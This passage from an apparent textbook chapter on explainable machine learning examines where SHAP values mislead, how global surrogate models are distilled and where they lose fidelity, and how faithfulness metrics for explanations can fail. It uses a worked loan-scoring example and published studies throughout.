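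A relevant feature can also get a SHAP value of exactly zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model with two yes/no features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. For the input (1,1), the first feature guarantees the output by itself, but it gets a SHAP value of 0, while the second gets +0.25. Learning the first feature's value raises the expected output by 0.25 if we don't yet know the second and lowers it by 0.25 if we do, so the two contributions cancel. *Null importance* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation and adds that the meaning of a zero depends on the value function.

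Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's rule. Their correction gives a coalition of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature model, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0. In general, a corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how far each fact in a database is responsible for the answer to a query. It too finds that SHAP doesn't satisfy a natural condition on irrelevant items, and it suggests alternatives that keep Shapley's rule.

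Corrected SHAP scores are NP-hard to compute even for some types of classifier whose ordinary SHAP values are tractable. A version that is easier to compute keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with a yes/no value for whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and this version did so in none. It can still fail on models with a yes/no output.

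Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, constructed a continuous model with the same flaw, so the problem is not limited to yes/no features. They also compared feature rankings from ordinary SHAP with those from nuSHAP, which estimates corrected scores, on 11 data sets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers, at most 0.43 on seven of the others, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for the digits.

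Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is more useful, because the two scores measure different things. Corrected scores also leave out information that an applicant needs. They are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for employment both when the bank refuses (0,0,1) and when it approves (1,1,1). Yet either low income or high debt alone guarantees refusal, while only high income and low debt together guarantee approval. A list of the minimal sufficient sets would show this difference.

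### Causes in the world and patterns in the data

Someone who understands what a SHAP value means for the model can still go wrong by treating it as a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME explanations. Of these, 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model.

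Some of these conclusions were causal. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023), for example, claimed that their SHAP explanations revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly. That advice works only if changing a service changes how satisfied guests are. A model can predict satisfaction just as well from a feature that is only correlated with it, and SHAP will attribute part of the prediction to that feature. *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes SHAP values as "predictive attributions, not causal effects". The model can't supply causal information. Bucur (2025) recommends adding it to a SHAP analysis where it is available, for example as a partial diagram of which features influence which.

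Other conclusions are about the data but not about causes, such as "customers who score high on this feature are more likely to leave". Ragodos and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME recover marginal effects, meaning how the outcome varies with each feature in the data. They simulated data with only linear effects, so the true effects were known, and trained black-box models on it. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, often had the wrong sign, and got worse as the number of features grew. They failed to match even when the model predicted well and had access to all the relevant features, and those features were independent of each other.

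SHAP would fail this test even with a perfect model. Suppose each extra year in a job adds 2 points to a repayment score, and the average applicant has spent 8 years in theirs. Employment then gets a SHAP value of +4 for someone with 10 years, 0 for someone with 8 and −10 for someone with 3. A researcher who looked only at the last person might report that long employment lowers the score. Dividing the first and last values by each person's difference from the average (+2 and −5 years) gives the correct 2 points per year. Ragodos and colleagues found that this adjustment helps with real models but does not eliminate the problem. They recommend that researchers use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the data, then test those hypotheses by other means.

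Shapley values can also mislead people who are deciding which data to collect. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), each of three measurements equals the previous one plus random noise, and the outcome depends only on the third. Once we know the third measurement, the first adds no information about the outcome. But if we use Shapley's rule to divide the 3 units of explained variance, the first gets 1/3 of a unit, the second 5/6 and the third 11/6. The first measurement's share is positive because it is informative when the other two are missing.

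### The questions SHAP does answer

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its role in discoveries published in leading journals and its 34,000 citations by May 2025, and reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour. A better defence is that most of these objections fault SHAP for not answering questions it wasn't built to answer. SHAP divides the gap between one output and the average output of a chosen group among the input features, and an exact calculation does this correctly. Kumar and colleagues doubt that most people want this from an explanation, and they are surely right in the case of a declined applicant.

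| Question about the applicant (0,0,1) | Correct answer | Do exact marginal SHAP values give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which features account for the score being 0.05 below average? | Income −0.075, debt −0.075, employment +0.10 | Yes, by Shapley's rule |
| Does the model use income at all? | Yes | Yes, because the value is not zero |
| Would a higher income alone raise the score? | No | No |
| What would lead to approval? | Higher income and lower debt together | No |
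| Do low-income borrowers default more often? | Depends on the repayment records | No |
| Would paying off debt make this person more likely to repay a loan? | Depends on cause and effect | No |

An analyst at the bank might ask the first question to learn why a score is unusual and whether the features responsible look sensible. The second matters to an auditor. Marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, so a nonzero exact value for a forbidden feature proves that the model uses it. But a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. For example, when the background contains only approved applicants, income gets exactly 0 for the applicant (1,0,1), although the bank's model requires a high income for every approval.

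## Model distillation: how a surrogate is built, and when it misleads

SHAP values did not show the declined applicant that approval required both a higher income and lower debt. Model distillation produces a small, readable copy of the whole model, called a global surrogate, that could show this because a reader can trace any applicant through it. Whether the surrogate describes the black box depends on how closely their predictions match, and on which inputs.

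### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. They can be the black box's own training rows, new rows without labels, or invented rows that resemble real ones.
2. Query the black box on each input and record its outputs. These replace the true labels, so a surrogate for the bank's model learns how the bank would score an applicant, not whether the applicant repaid.
3. Fit a readable model to the outputs. Common choices are a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first one that applies gives the output) and an additive model, which adds up one coefficient or curve for each feature.
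4. Measure fidelity on inputs held back from the fitting. For decisions, this is the rate of agreement. For scores, it is usually R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f is the black box's output, g is the surrogate's and f̄ is the average of f.
5. Read the surrogate as an account of the black box.

Every step affects the explanation. For example, employment affects the loan model's scores but never changes a decision. A surrogate will therefore include employment if the bank's auditor records scores in step 2, but leave it out if the auditor records only decisions.

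### Explanation and compression

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, describe the original aim as transferring what a large "teacher" model has learned to a faster "student" with little loss of accuracy. The student may be another neural network that people can't interpret, but a student used for explanation must be interpretable, and it is judged by how well it matches the teacher.

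The two aims conflict when the teacher is wrong. If a network approves someone it should have declined and the student declines them, the student makes the better decision but explains the network less well, because it hides the mistake. The decision tree that classified DNA sequences had this flaw, since it matched the correct class more often than it matched the network.

Tan and colleagues tested whether their surrogates described the network or the data. They trained a large and a small network on data generated from a known formula, and the small network's typical error was more than three times the large one's. The large network's surrogate followed the formula closely, while the small network's surrogate captured only its general shape. This is what an explanation should do, since the small network had learned only that shape.

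### Growing a tree from queries

Ordinary decision-tree algorithms run short of data as the tree grows. Halving a data set of 303 heart patients four times leaves about 19 patients in each group. A surrogate avoids this problem because the black box can label as many new cases as the algorithm needs. TREPAN, a method Craven and Shavlik introduced in the 1990s, considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. It creates the extra cases by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, within the limits set by earlier splits.

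TREPAN also chooses where to extend the tree, by giving each node a priority:

priority = share of cases that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

If 40% of cases reach a node and the tree matches the network on 90% of them, the node's priority is 0.04. If 10% reach another node and the tree matches the network on half of them, that node's priority is 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. A split can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold. For example, testing whether an applicant has both high income and low debt (2 of 2) reproduces all eight of the bank's decisions.

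On the heart data, the extracted tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network itself and 71.0% for C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the data directly. On a data set about protein-coding DNA, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees averaged 10 internal nodes while C4.5's had 155, although each TREPAN node applies a more complicated test.

Drawing each feature separately ignores correlations, so TREPAN can query the black box on unrealistic cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the correlations, and sampled directly from the region each node covers. Their trees had higher fidelity than those built by CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all 12 tasks, though sometimes by very little. They also proved that, as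 the number of samples increases, the extracted tree approaches the one their procedure would build with unlimited queries. That tree may still differ from the black box, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fidelity.

### The best additive surrogate of the loan model

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the additive formula that best fits the bank's scores is

g = −0.05 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.2·E

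LIME gave the same coefficients when it weighted all inputs equally, because it was then solving the same problem. We can see what the formula leaves out by rewriting the model's combined term:

0.6·I·D = −0.15 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.6·(I − ½)·(D − ½)

An additive surrogate can include everything except the last part, which is +0.15 for applicants with both or neither of high income and low debt, and −0.15 for those with only one. The surrogate therefore misses every applicant's score by 0.15. The average squared error is 0.0225 and the variance of the scores is 0.0775, so R² is 1 − 0.0225/0.0775, or 71%.

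| Income | Debt | Model's score (short / long employment) | Surrogate's score (short / long employment) | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 0.10 / 0.30 | −0.05 / 0.15 | declined |
| low | low | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.45 | declined |
| high | high | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.45 | declined |
| high | low | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.75 | approved |

The surrogate matches all eight decisions, but its formula always adds 0.3 for high income, which is too much for applicants with high debt and too little for everyone else. The perfect match also depends on the cut-off. The bank's model would make the same decisions with a cut-off of 0.4 or 0.6, but at 0.4 the surrogate would approve two kinds of applicant whom the bank declines, and at 0.6 it would decline one whom the bank approves.

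Tan and colleagues explain that, in general, an additive surrogate absorbs whatever part of an interaction can be written as separate effects and leaves the rest as error. Their surrogates use a flexible curve for each feature, so they can describe an effect that rises and then falls, but not one that depends on another feature. When the researchers added three interactions to their known formula, the surrogate's typical error in imitating the large network rose from about 0.07 to 0.35. One interaction, the product of two features, did not affect the second feature's curve because the first feature was equally often positive and negative, so the product was zero on average.

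On real data, the surrogate's fidelity to the network varied. For a model of online loans, the surrogate's outputs differed from the network's by 1.7 points, slightly less than the network's own error against the true scores (1.9). For a model of bicycle rentals, the surrogate differed from the network by 0.92, while the network's error against the true values was only 0.38. This is probably because rentals depend on combinations of features, such as a rush hour that occurs only on working days.

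### Trees with formulas in their leaves

A newer kind of surrogate divides the inputs into regions with a decision tree and fits a separate additive formula in each. In the loan model, one split on debt is enough to reproduce every score. The formula is 0.1 + 0.6·I + 0.2·E for applicants with low debt and 0.1 + 0.2·E for those with high debt, so the reader can see that income counts only when debt is low.

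Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms for growing model-based trees (SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree) in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. They ran each 100 times on simulated data with known interactions. In one simulation, the right answer was four regions with a straight-line formula in each. SLIM and GUIDE consistently found four regions when explaining a boosted-tree model. MOB and CTree tended to split on a less useful feature, so they needed more regions and still matched the black box less well.

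In another simulation, the effect of one continuous feature changed gradually with another. A small number of regions can only approximate a gradual change, and with the loosest stopping rules all four algorithms produced trees averaging 13 to 16 leaves. Fidelity was above 0.99, but the reader would have to compare more than a dozen formulas. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for smooth interactions, where their trees are more stable. The simulations were small, with three or four features, so the ranking may not hold on real data.

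Global surrogates can also be built from local ones. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with hundreds of local explanations, often one for each row of data, and selects a few that together approximate the black box. One version maximises coverage, the share of rows that at least one selected explanation matches within a set tolerance. It adds explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most new rows, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that number of explanations. The paper reports that five are often enough.

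Coverage can overstate how good an explanation is, because each row counts as covered if any formula fits it. In the loan model, narrow-kernel LIME gives 0.1 + 0.2·E for the applicant with no advantages and −0.5 + 0.6·I + 0.6·D + 0.2·E for the one with all three. Together, these formulas match all eight scores. But a reader with only the two formulas doesn't know which one applies to a new applicant, whereas a tree supplies that rule.

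### Same outputs, different reasons

Bastani and colleagues write that if a surrogate approximates a black box well, it "mirrors the computation" the black box performs. The additive surrogate of the loan model is a counterexample, at least if fidelity means agreement on decisions. It makes the same decision as the bank on every applicant but adds points for income where the bank adds none. Agreement on scores is stronger evidence that the computations match, but if the fitting data contain only some kinds of applicant, two models can give identical scores on all of them and still respond differently when one feature changes.

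*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with language models. Researchers often examine an open model, whose internals they can inspect, to try to learn about a closed one that they can only query. The open model is then a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed one. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

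For each question, a sentence's attribution is the change in a model's log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), when that sentence alone is deleted. If two models rely on the same sentences, their attributions should rise and fall together. The table shows the median agreement between pairs of models, measured as r², the squared correlation.

| Questions included | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
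|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |

Across all questions, models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which sentences mattered. Repeating the measurements gave an agreement of at least 0.913, so random variation between runs was not the main cause. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168.

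The other rows of the table complicate this result. Two models that usually answer correctly will have similar predictions whatever their reasons, because both give high log-odds when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no. Among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap disappears. In the last row it reverses, but that comparison is hard to interpret because it includes only questions that both models get right. This narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower their correlation. The study therefore shows that a close match in predictions is weak evidence of a match in attributions, but not that models always agree less on reasons than on answers.

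Similar internals were even weaker evidence. The open models had nearly the same attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of a text, with a median agreement of 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (0.002).

Stand-ins did better on some questions than others. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On that third, a word-overlap method reached 63% and chance was 29%, so picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would probably have done fairly well too. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on attributions before using a stand-in to explain another model. They could not do this for the Claude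 and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the probabilities that the test requires.

### Groups hidden by a good average

A surrogate can match the black box well on average but poorly for a particular group. In the version of the loan population where income and debt are correlated, 80% of applicants have either both high income and low debt or neither. The best additive surrogate is now 0.04 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.2·E. Its R² is 85%, up from 71%, but it no longer matches every decision.

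| Applicants | Share of population | Decisions that match the bank's |
|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt | 40% | 100% |
| Low income and high debt | 40% | 100% |
| High income and high debt | 10% | 50% |
| Low income and low debt | 10% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% |

For applicants with only one of the two advantages, the surrogate does no better than chance. It gives those with long employment a score of 0.54, enough for approval, while the bank's model gives them 0.3. The error grew to 0.24 in the two small groups, but the overall fit improved because most applicants belong to the two large groups, where the error shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

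Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps between groups defined by sex or race. One of their measures is the largest shortfall of any group:

gap = average fidelity − fidelity for the worst-matched group

In the loan example, this is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points. The study used four data sets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each data set, the researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then imitated each of these models with an additive model and with a small decision tree.

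The largest gap came from the bar exam data, which has five racial groups. The additive surrogate matched the neural network's predictions 13.5 percentage points less often for the worst-matched group than on average, and the tree surrogate 11.5 points less often. On the other three data sets, the gap never exceeded 1.5 points. The worst-matched group was not always the smallest.

The result also depends on how fidelity is measured. When a decision tree imitated the logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, its accuracy in matching the regression's predictions was only 0.6 points below average for the worse-matched sex. But the tree's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks the patients the regression predicts will die above the others, differed by 8.1 points between men and women. Few patients die, so a surrogate can match most predictions without ranking patients well.

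Local explanations had gaps too. LIME's gap reached 21.4 points for the neural network on the bar exam data. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but only because its values match the model's output by construction.

Gaps matter especially to an auditor who uses a surrogate to check whether a black box is fair. One common test compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

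difference in the surrogate − difference in the black box = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

where the error is the surrogate's output minus the black box's. If the surrogate overstates approvals by 3 points for men and understates them by 2 points for women, the auditor will overestimate men's advantage by 5 points. On the bar exam data, the tree surrogate of the neural network would have misstated the difference between two racial groups by 4.9 points on average. Errors of this kind can be accidental, but people can also deliberately produce explanations that make a biased model look fair.

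Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by giving the tree surrogates equal numbers of cases from each group, but this didn't help consistently. Making the black box fairer had mixed results. For the tree on the bar exam data, the average difference in accuracy between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the difference in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

### Inputs unlike the fitting data

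The rule "approve anyone with high income" looked perfect on records that contained no one with both high income and high debt. A test on held-back records would not expose the rule's flaw, because those records also contain no such people.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a milder version of this problem with California house prices. He trained a neural network on the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and then tested both on the poorest and richest tenths. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth, but only 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always lower fidelity, and the middle-range R² could not be used to predict in which tail fidelity would drop.

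The richest tenth also shows that a surrogate's fidelity is a poor guide to its accuracy. The surrogate matched the network equally well there and in the middle range, yet the network predicted prices considerably better than the surrogate in the middle range and less well in the richest tenth. The network's predictions were much worse in the richest tenth, and the accuracy of the cruder surrogate happened to fall less.

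### Trees that change when the sample is redrawn

Two short trees reproduce all of the bank's decisions. One tests income first and then, if income is high, debt. The other tests debt first. Both refuse an applicant with low income and high debt after one test, but the reason appears to be low income in one tree and high debt in the other. The two features are equally good for the first split, so which tree the algorithm grows depends on chance differences in the sample. More queries will not break this tie, and the theorem by Bastani and colleagues does not cover it because it assumes that there are no exact ties.

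In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) tested how often a surrogate tree changes when it is regrown from a new sample. They trained a random forest on each of eight data sets, then grew 100 surrogate trees for each forest without changing the forest. Each tree was grown from a new sample of invented cases nine times the size of the training data. On seven of the data sets, at least 93 of the 100 trees were different, and on the eighth, 70 were. These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because two trees count as different even if their only difference is slightly different split thresholds.

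Their remedy is to keep sampling until the choice of each split is clear. At each node, the algorithm measures how far the best split leads its rivals, in standard errors. If the lead is Z and the required lead is Z*, it raises the number of cases from n to about

n × (Z* / Z)²

If the lead is 0.5 and the required lead is 1.28, for example, the algorithm needs about 6.6 times as many cases. It stops at 500,000 cases per split, because two nearly equal splits could otherwise keep it sampling indefinitely. Sampling this way reduced the number of different trees to between 4 and 41. For an 88-question depression test, 86 of the 100 trees were identical. The most common tree uses at most five questions per patient and matches the forest's output about 90% of the time.

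The stable trees matched the forests no better than the unstable ones did, so no one could have detected the instability from a fidelity score. Zhou and colleagues note that retraining the forest on new data might change even their stable trees, but they did not test this.

Bastani and colleagues also found that better sampling reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk and compared the nodes in matching positions. On average, 52% of the nodes were the same between two trees built with 2,000 samples, and 67% were the same with 20,000. An older method that generates cases less efficiently reached only 22% and 25%.

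### Losing what made the black box accurate

People usually accept a black box because it predicts better than a simple model, so they may want to know which patterns it has learned that a simple model missed. A surrogate with high fidelity can still leave out those patterns. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, which most people would consider a good match.

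| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model by 0.09, and the surrogate missed 0.08 of the variation in the network's outputs. A seemingly small loss of fidelity can therefore be as large as the whole benefit of using a network. The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model because it also copied some of the network's mistakes.

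This result comes from one network and one data set, and a linear formula is about the crudest surrogate available, so it doesn't show that surrogates in general are less accurate than simple models trained on the data. But anyone who uses a surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs should check its accuracy as well as its fidelity, and compare it with a model of the same kind trained on the true outcomes.

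### When a surrogate can be trusted

A surrogate is fully reliable as an account of a model's outputs if it gives the same output as the model for every possible input. Checking this for the loan model takes eight queries. Larger models have too many possible inputs to check one at a time, but some kinds of model have a structure that a computer can search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that guarantee an exact match. One of these, the born-again tree, replaces a forest of decision trees with a single tree that gives identical outputs.

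Another method removes trees from a forest and reweights the rest. It finds weights that reproduce the original forest's outputs on a small set of inputs, then searches for any input on which the old and new forests disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input to the set and repeats the process until no such input exists. Similar methods find neurons that can be removed from certain neural networks without changing any prediction.

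These guarantees have two limits. The search uses the model's internal structure, so someone who can only query the model can't run it. An exact copy may also be unreadable, since even a smaller neural network is hard to interpret and a born-again tree can be very large. Some recent methods shrink forests further by requiring an exact match only on realistic inputs, so the smaller forest may give different predictions on unusual ones.

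Without such a guarantee, random testing can still put an upper bound on how often a surrogate disagrees with the black box. If the two agree on all n randomly chosen cases, the rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 applicants, that bound is 0.1%. But a group that makes up 1% of applicants will have only about 30 people in the sample, so the bound for that group is about 10%. Neither bound applies to applicants from a different population.

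An imperfect surrogate can still suggest what to test. Tan and colleagues used theirs to check a credit-scoring network against 16 features that were each supposed to move the score in one direction. Fifteen did, but the sixteenth, the number of months since a person last opened an account, appeared to move it the wrong way. When they varied that feature for everyone in the data and queried the network directly, 70% of the predictions moved the wrong way. Because this evidence came from querying the network, it doesn't depend on the surrogate's fidelity.

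The bank could also let the surrogate make the decisions. As Zhou and colleagues note, the tree is then a reasonable explanation of how each prediction comes about, even if chance partly determined its shape. But the surrogate is less accurate than the original model, and that loss may be avoidable. In the insurance example, a linear model trained on actual costs was as readable as the surrogate and predicted those costs better.

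## How faithfulness is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula, but nobody knows the correct explanation for a real black box, so researchers use indirect metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups. Two metrics meant to measure the same property can give conflicting results. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven earlier surveys, researchers rarely acknowledge these conflicts and often introduce a metric without saying which property it measures.

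### Surrogate fit

The simplest score is fidelity, which applies to explanations that make their own predictions. As with distilled surrogates, it is the rate at which those predictions match the model's when the outputs are decisions, and usually R² when they are numerical.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the inputs tested. LIME's narrow-kernel formula for the applicant (1,1,1) perfectly fits that applicant and the three who differ from them in one feature, but its R² across all eight kinds of applicant is −0.16, which is worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

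Another weakness of agreement is that, when most decisions are the same, a surrogate can score well without using any features. A surrogate that declines everyone matches the bank on six of the eight kinds of applicant, or 75%, the same as the rule "approve anyone with high income".

### Deletion and insertion

A ranking of features makes no predictions, so researchers test it by changing the input. In a deletion test, they remove features one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and record how far the model's output falls. "Removing" a feature usually means replacing it with a neutral value, such as zero or the mean. A common score is the average fall over the d steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

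AOPC = (1/d) × Σ over k from 1 to d of [ f(x) − f(x without its top k features) ]

A high score means the output fell early, so the explanation ranked features the model depends on near the top. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If the ranking is faithful, the output should rise early.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) also runs the deletion test in reverse order, starting with the least important feature, and subtracts that result from the normal one. The table shows all three versions for the loan applicant (1,1,1), who scores 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

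| Ranking of the features | Deletion: average fall | Insertion: average rise | Normal deletion minus reverse deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, employment | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| income, employment, debt | 0.733 | 0.333 | 0 |
| employment, income, debt | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.067 |

Losing either high income or low debt lowers this applicant's score by 0.6, while losing long employment lowers it by 0.2, so the ranking in the top row is the sensible one. The ranking that puts debt last does best on the deletion test because debt has no further effect once income is gone, so removing employment next lowers the applicant's score sooner. That same ranking does worst on the insertion test. The subtraction puts the sensible ranking first in this example, but researchers using only ordinary deletion would have picked the wrong explanation.

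Deletion also creates inputs unlike those in the training data. In the earlier example where high income always comes with low debt, 0.6·I·D and 0.6·I give every real applicant the same score. But if we delete low debt from (1,1,1), the output falls by 0.6 under the first formula and not at all under the second. Whether an explanation that ranks debt first is rated good or bad therefore depends on the model's output for high income with high debt, a combination no real applicant has. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square also creates an unrealistic input.

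ROAR, one of the measures that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends, deals with this by retraining the model after removing the top-ranked features from the whole data set. It then measures how much accuracy is lost. The new model has been trained on inputs of this kind, but it is not the model being explained. If the data contain a second copy of the debt column, the new model can switch to the copy and remain accurate, even if the original model relied entirely on the removed column.

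The replacement value can also hide a feature's effect. For the declined applicant (0,0,1), setting income or debt to 0 changes nothing because both are already 0. Only replacing employment changes the output, so the test favours explanations that rank employment first, even though it is the one feature that can't change this applicant's decision.

AOPC is measured in the units of the model's output, so comparisons across data sets are unreliable. Spieker and colleagues report values of 0.73 to 0.88 for SHAP on models of California house prices and 0.27 to 0.36 on models of wine quality. Part of that difference may come from the different scales of prices and wine scores.

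### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion check only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks the numbers as well:

infidelity = average over perturbations p of [ p·e − (f(x) − f(x − p)) ]²

Here e is the list of attributions and p is the list of amounts by which the test lowers each feature. The product p·e is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature, which is the fall in output that the explanation implies. The formula compares this with the actual fall, so 0 is a perfect score. An online catalogue by DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes several related measures. Some perturb the input differently, and some use the correlation between the implied and actual falls instead of the squared difference.

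These choices can determine which explanation scores best. For (1,1,1), p·e is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. We can remove one feature at a time or try all seven combinations.

| Explanation of (1,1,1) | Income, debt, employment | Infidelity, one feature at a time | Infidelity, all seven combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrowest kernel | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 0.103 |
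| LIME, equal weights | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| SHAP, all eight kinds as background | 0.225, 0.225, 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.118 |

Narrow-kernel LIME exactly predicts the effect of removing a single feature but overstates the effect of removing income and debt together, so equal-weight LIME scores better on the full set of removals. If correlation replaces squared difference as the measure, all three explanations score a perfect 1 on single removals, so the test can't distinguish them.

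SHAP was computed correctly, but it comes last in both columns because its values account for the gap between 0.9 and the average score of 0.35, while the test removes advantages until the applicant scores 0.1. If we use the applicant with no advantages as SHAP's only background row, SHAP gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and it ties with equal-weight LIME. A claim that one method has lower infidelity than another is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbations and background data were used.

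### Sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues also proposed two measures of stability:

max-sensitivity = max over x′ within distance ε of x of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

avg-sensitivity = average of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ over sampled x′ within distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the explanation of x. A low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The stability indices for LIME, by contrast, compare repeated runs on a single input.

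A worthless explanation can get a perfect sensitivity score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves this with a method that draws one random list of attributions and returns it for every input. Because the explanation never changes, its sensitivity is exactly 0, even though it depends on neither the input nor the model.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested both measures on cases where they knew what the result should be. They trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles, and took the exact explanation of each prediction from the image's path through the tree. Both measures gave these explanations the ideal score of 0. Then they used random noise for the explanations and predictions. A sound measure should give a poor stability score here, but neither identified the random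 explanations as faulty.

Two of these researchers, Miquel Miró and Gabriel Moyà of the University of the Balearic Islands, published a larger study in 2026. According to Diario de Mallorca's *Dos investigadores mallorquines alertan sobre las limitaciones de la IA*, the study put metrics through three tests, which used perfect explanations, unstable models and random explanations. No metric passed all three consistently, even in simple settings, and some indicated high robustness for random explanations. Passing would not have shown that a metric was reliable, either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had presented their earlier tests as a way to discard bad metrics, because a metric that works in a simple case may still fail in a real one.

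The test with perfect explanations also needs care, because a small change can send an input down a different branch of a tree. The correct explanation then changes, and a metric that showed perfect stability would be wrong. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) criticizes stability metrics for image models on related grounds. Most of these metrics don't check whether the prediction stayed the same, so they don't distinguish a fragile explanation from a model that responded to the change.

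Comparing only inputs with the same prediction helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The loan applicants (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) both score 0.3, but a higher income would help only the first. An explanation meant to show the effect of a higher income should therefore differ between these two applicants.

### Comparison with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by explaining a model that is simple enough to read. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, did this with a set of rules trained on each of three credit data sets: one from the scoring company FICO, one of German borrowers and one of loan applications. A rule might be "income below a certain amount", and the model rejects anyone who meets at least one rule.

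LIME's explanations of tabular data also list conditions of this form, so Zhong and colleagues could treat them as rules. They predicted a refusal for any applicant in the test data who matched an explanation, and compared these predictions with the model's decisions. A false positive is an applicant who matches the explanation but whom the model accepts.

| Data set | False positive rate with LIME's explanations |
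|---|---|
| FICO | 19.78% |
| German credit | 15.71% |
| Loan applications | 3.33% |

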